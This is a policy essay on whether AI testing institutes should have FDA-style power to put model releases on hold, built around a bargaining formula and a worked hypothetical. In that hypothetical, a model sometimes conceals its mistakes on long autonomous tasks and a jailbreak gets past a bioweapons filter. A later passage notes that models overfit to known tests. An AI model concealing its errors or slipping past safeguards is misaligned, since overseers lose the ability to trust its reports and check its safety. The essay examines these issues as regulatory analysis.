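It would also be hard to specify what data early AI tests should collect. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, says that earlier tests of AI agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight, and missed errors in the steps before it. Toxicologists have conventions for what a rat study should contain, but the US government has no standard process for testing how safely agents operate.

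A drug company can read the grounds for a clinical hold before it writes its protocol. AI developers had nothing comparable in June, when the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for releasing a powerful model. The White House later finalized a testing framework but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

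### The formula without a hold power

The fuller bargaining formula, *c* < *q* × *D* + *R* + *S*, also applies to an AI developer. *q* is the chance that the government will block the release if the developer refuses a change, and *D* is the developer's loss from a block. *R* and *S* again stand for later dealings with the government and the developer's own interest in the change.

UK AISI can't block a release, so *q* is close to zero, and the developer should accept only if

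*c* < *R* + *S*

*S* can still be large. The developer's staff may worry about the same danger as the testers, or a bank may refuse to buy an agent that hackers can take over. A scandal would also hurt the company's reputation. *R* includes political pressure, since a company that ignores government testers gives lawmakers a reason to require testing.

That pressure has grown since the November elections. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, and that four in five Americans want safety rules for AI even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favor, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. So developers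 may reasonably expect to keep the right to refuse for a while.

In the United States, *q* has probably been nonzero since June 12, when the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer.

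OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, and a twelve-day limited launch was not a large concession. Still, the episode resembles what happens when an FDA reviewer calls on day 20. An official made a request, and the company, which had just seen what could happen to those who refused, agreed without being ordered to.

But the legal basis for such an order is much weaker than the FDA's. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries but applied to foreign nationals in general. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although users never receive the model itself. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

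So an American developer has to guess *q* from the political mood in Washington. The developer may agree to trivial requests out of fear and refuse a serious one because it doesn't realize that officials would act on it. The testers can't help much, because they don't decide whether to impose export controls.

### Two requests to one developer

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on October 1 and gives it to a testing institute a month earlier. The testers find two problems.

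The first is a jailbreak that gets past the filter for questions about biological weapons. The developer can retrain the filter in a week for $2 million without delaying the launch. The second is that the model sometimes conceals its mistakes when it works alone on long tasks. The testers want the developer to retrain the model and have it tested again, which would take two months. The developer expects to earn an extra $100 million a month from the new model, so the delay would cost $200 million.

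| In millions of dollars | New filter | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change (*c*) | 2 | 200 |
| Value to the developer (*S*) | 10 | 40 |
| Harm to later dealings if it refuses (*R*) | 3 | 10 |
| Most it would pay without a hold power (*R* + *S*) | 13 | 50 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

The developer fixes the filter and launches on October 1. It may offer a compromise on the concealed mistakes, such as $5 million of monitoring software, and the testers can't make the developer do more.

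Now suppose that the institute can order a hold. To get the hold lifted, the developer would have to retrain the model anyway and then wait another month for a decision, so *D* is $100 million. It should accept a change if

*c* < *S* + (*q* × *D* + *R*) / (1 − *q*)

If *R* and *S* are zero, this is the same as the earlier formula for a drug company that has to make the change to get its hold lifted. For the two-month delay, the formula gives:

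| Chance of a hold if the developer refuses (*q*) | Most it would pay for the change |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million |
| 0.3 | $97 million |
| 0.6 | $215 million |
| 0.9 | $1,040 million |

The developer should accept the delay if it thinks a hold is more than about 58 percent likely. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, it postpones the launch after a phone call, without an order from the institute.

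The developer would have fixed the filter anyway, so the power to impose a hold makes no difference there. That power also doesn't ensure that the testers are right. If the concealed mistakes were harmless, the developer would still give way at *q* = 0.6, and its customers would wait two months without any benefit.

A fine is a weaker threat than a hold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would ban developers from deploying covered models unless they took part in a federal evaluation program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Sixty days at the minimum rate would cost $60 million. If the fine were the only consequence, our developer would release the model on time and pay it.

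The invented developer may be too cynical. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no government had ordered it to. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI likewise shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. *S* can evidently be large enough to justify a long delay, and an institute with convincing evidence might increase it.

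But both companies acted on their own judgment, which is easier than accepting someone else's. Anthropic has also had new shareholders to answer to since its stock market debut in November. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, the company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, and about 80 percent of that is non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part averages roughly $3.5 billion a month, due whether or not a new model is on sale. But investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, though one day's price isn't enough to show why.

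### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several researchers have proposed giving regulators a power like the FDA's. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who wants developers to prove to a federal regulator that their systems are safe (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026; Sky News Arabia, *"FDA" for AI*, 2026). Hinton noted that satisfying the FDA takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and said AI needs something similar at a minimum.

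He was describing the approval a company needs to sell a drug, which requires far more than an IND. Critics of an "FDA for AI" are usually thinking of approval too. Sacks told the G20 that such an agency would be a "disaster" because new medicines can take years to reach the market.

A thirty-day review would be a smaller burden. If a company finishes a model every two months and each one waits thirty days, it still releases a model every two months, but customers get each one a month later. The regulator would need enough staff, however. Five developers working at that speed would submit 30 models a year, and CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026.

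The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, looks for lessons in how the FDA oversees drugs and medical devices. Stein and Dunlop discussed the report in Tech Policy Press's *An FDA for AI?* and favored approval points where developers must make the case for their products. A regulator that can refuse approval gets better information, and its staff become more skilled by judging successive cases. In our comparison, approval points would supply the missing data, strengthen the reviewers' knowledge, and add the power to impose a hold.

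Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist cited earlier on companies' fear of the FDA, also considers the idea in "An FDA for AI?", a paper with Ezell. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation but not introduce it immediately. It makes three urgent recommendations and four more for governments to pursue before they apply such rules to the most advanced models. This order makes sense, because an agency that could block models but not evaluate them would have to either approve everything or block models on a hunch.

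AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, is more skeptical of copying the FDA's approach directly. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) treats the FDA as a source of lessons, not a road map. Its *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that the approach fits particular applications best, and that reviewing the underlying general-purpose models could be intractable. A migraine pill has one purpose and a fixed dose, but a general-purpose model may write poetry for one customer and run a power company's software for another, so reviewers can't test every use.

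This objection is weaker for a review limited to a few severe dangers. Testers don't need to know everything else people will do with a model to check whether it helps a novice make a biological weapon. The AI Now Institute's other main point in *Lessons from the FDA Model* is that regulators should judge safety and efficacy together, while AI policy has looked mostly at risk. Judging both is essential for approving a drug, but even FDA reviewers don't ask for proof of efficacy before a first trial.

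Timing is a bigger problem for the analogy. An IND comes before anyone takes the drug, and a few consenting volunteers take it first, whereas releasing a model can expose the whole public at once. Some AI risks also begin before release, when the developer uses the model internally. In his November essay, Amodei therefore suggests, among other measures, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

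In the United States, a hold power would also have to survive in court. Just Security argued in June that any compulsory permit scheme would need statutory authority, and that judges would quickly block one without it. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that models generate speech, so requiring prior approval could be an unconstitutional prior restraint. If courts agreed that the First Amendment applied, a law would have a better chance with clear standards, short deadlines and a burden of proof on the government. The FDA's hold rules have the first two, but they put little burden of proof on the agency, because an official can stop a trial when information is missing.

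### Would developers become more guarded?

People who prefer voluntary testing can point to the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic have already fixed. The James Madison Institute argued in May 2026 that developers could share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law.

Giving testers the power to put a launch on hold could also make companies less open with them, which would make the tests less useful. Anthropic gave testers a list of weaknesses it already knew about. If those testers could stop its next launch, its lawyers might advise it to share only what the law required, and its engineers might stop writing such lists.

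Drug sponsors facing a hold tend to send the FDA too much data, because missing information is itself a reason to stop a trial. If an AI law also made missing information a reason for a hold, developers would take a risk by withholding test results. That rule would work less well for information nobody thought to require, such as an engineer's suspicion that a filter fails in Welsh. The law could protect voluntary disclosures by giving developers a fixed time to repair a weakness they report themselves before the regulator could order a hold over it. However, a developer might then report a serious flaw just to delay a hold.

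Voluntary cooperation also depends on its remaining easy for the company. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from earlier broken commitments that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies" (Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*). Even a company acting in good faith can accept twenty small fixes and refuse one large one, and its record will look excellent because it accepted nearly every request.

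The companies' published accounts fit this prediction, since they describe changes to safeguards but no case of an institute delaying a launch. They can't confirm it, because no one has published a list of what the institutes asked for and didn't get, and the institutes may never have asked for a delay.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for risks from automated AI research. This is some evidence that a leading developer doesn't expect mandatory testing to ruin its relationship with testers, though a company that already pays for extensive testing may also like a law that makes its rivals do the same.

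### Why a law with few holds could still matter

Suppose Congress passes a hold law, and in the first year the regulator reviews 30 models and orders one hold. As with CBER's falling hold rate, the low number could result from active bargaining, safer submissions or weak review, so it wouldn't by itself show that the law has little effect.

If the regulator also secured fixes to 11 other models before ordering anything, it influenced 12 of the 30 releases. That count would overstate the law's effect if most of the fixes were like the filter in our example, because developers already make such changes voluntarily. The law should get credit mainly for expensive changes that developers would otherwise have refused, so an evaluation would have to record the cost of each change and compare it with the costs developers accepted before the law.

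A lack of holds wouldn't prove success either, because supporters of any idle regulator could claim that its influence is invisible. To support that claim, they would need records of potential hold issues and, ideally, independent testers who recheck a random sample of the models the regulator let through.

### The drawbacks of informal bargaining, and what remedies would cost

If governments copied the FDA's informal methods, they would also copy the secrecy. A regulator might use the same call to ask for a new filter and for a change to how the model answers questions about the president. The Center for American Progress worries about such secret demands, and about a president who blocks one company's model while approving a model from a competitor his family has invested in. A LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, objects that the administration classified details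 of a supposedly voluntary system, even though most employees at AI companies have no security clearance.

One remedy is a public log of every change the government requests, with its reasons and the developer's response. Writing it should take little time. If 30 reviews a year produced a dozen requests each, and each entry took two hours, the total would be 720 hours, less than half of one person's working year. Security is a bigger problem, because attackers could use a precise description of a jailbreak. The regulator would have to leave out technical details or publish the entry after the fix, perhaps 90 days later. Developers would also dislike a public record of their weaknesses, and might share less.

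A log doesn't help a developer that has already received an unlawful demand. The Center for American Progress also proposes judicial review and a possible congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. Judicial review takes time, though, and someone has to decide whether the model stays available in the meantime. The public bears the risk if it stays available, while the company may lose weeks of sales to an order later found illegal if it doesn't. Critics of government intervention have similar worries about improvised controls. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized the escalation against Anthropic, while allowing that readers might disagree with the company's strategy (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026)).

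Another danger is that the same people advise the developer and then judge the result. Testers who helped design a filter may not want to conclude that it failed. They may also make their own tests less informative by telling the developer exactly which questions a model failed, since the model will probably pass those questions next time. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn to do well on the test without becoming safer in general.

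The regulator could have one team advise the developer and another make the decision, using test questions the developer has never seen. This would be expensive for an institute like CAISI, which has $10 million a year, because it would need two sets of specialists and would have to keep commissioning new tests. The regulator would also lose the continuity that CDER seeks by keeping the same reviewers throughout.

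Anthropic's draft bill separates the roles further. Independent evaluators would report a severe risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide whether to stop the model. The government could act only if the model threatened to cause $1 billion in damage or to kill or injure more than 50 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Developers would have a known standard, but it is so high that *q* would be very small for a problem like the concealed mistakes in our example, which would be hard to connect to a particular disaster. Our developer would therefore launch on October 1.

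The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, which Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticizes as a conflict of interest. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the government could assign the evaluators. The FDA already relies partly on industry fees. The drawback is that the government would have to match evaluators to models well, and a developer might get a team that knows less about its systems than one it would have hired.

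Informal contact could also favor large developers. They can assign engineers to work with the testers and talk to them every day, as Anthropic did, but a company of twenty people can't. An analyst told Sky News Arabia that only the largest companies could afford an approval process like the FDA's, and that it would concentrate the market. He preferred holding developers liable for harm and requiring them to buy insurance, so that insurers would assess their models. That would be more flexible, but no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes that an approval law is supposed to prevent.

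A law could exempt less capable models and give small developers free advice, with the same published questions and deadlines for everyone. Free advice takes staff time away from reviewing the most powerful models. An exemption takes less staff time, but it may exempt a small model that specializes in something dangerous, such as designing viruses.

Deadlines help small companies because a regulator can't keep postponing their reviews. Gottheimer's bill goes further and lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. That is fair to the developer, but if reviewers are overworked, models they had no time to test can still be released.
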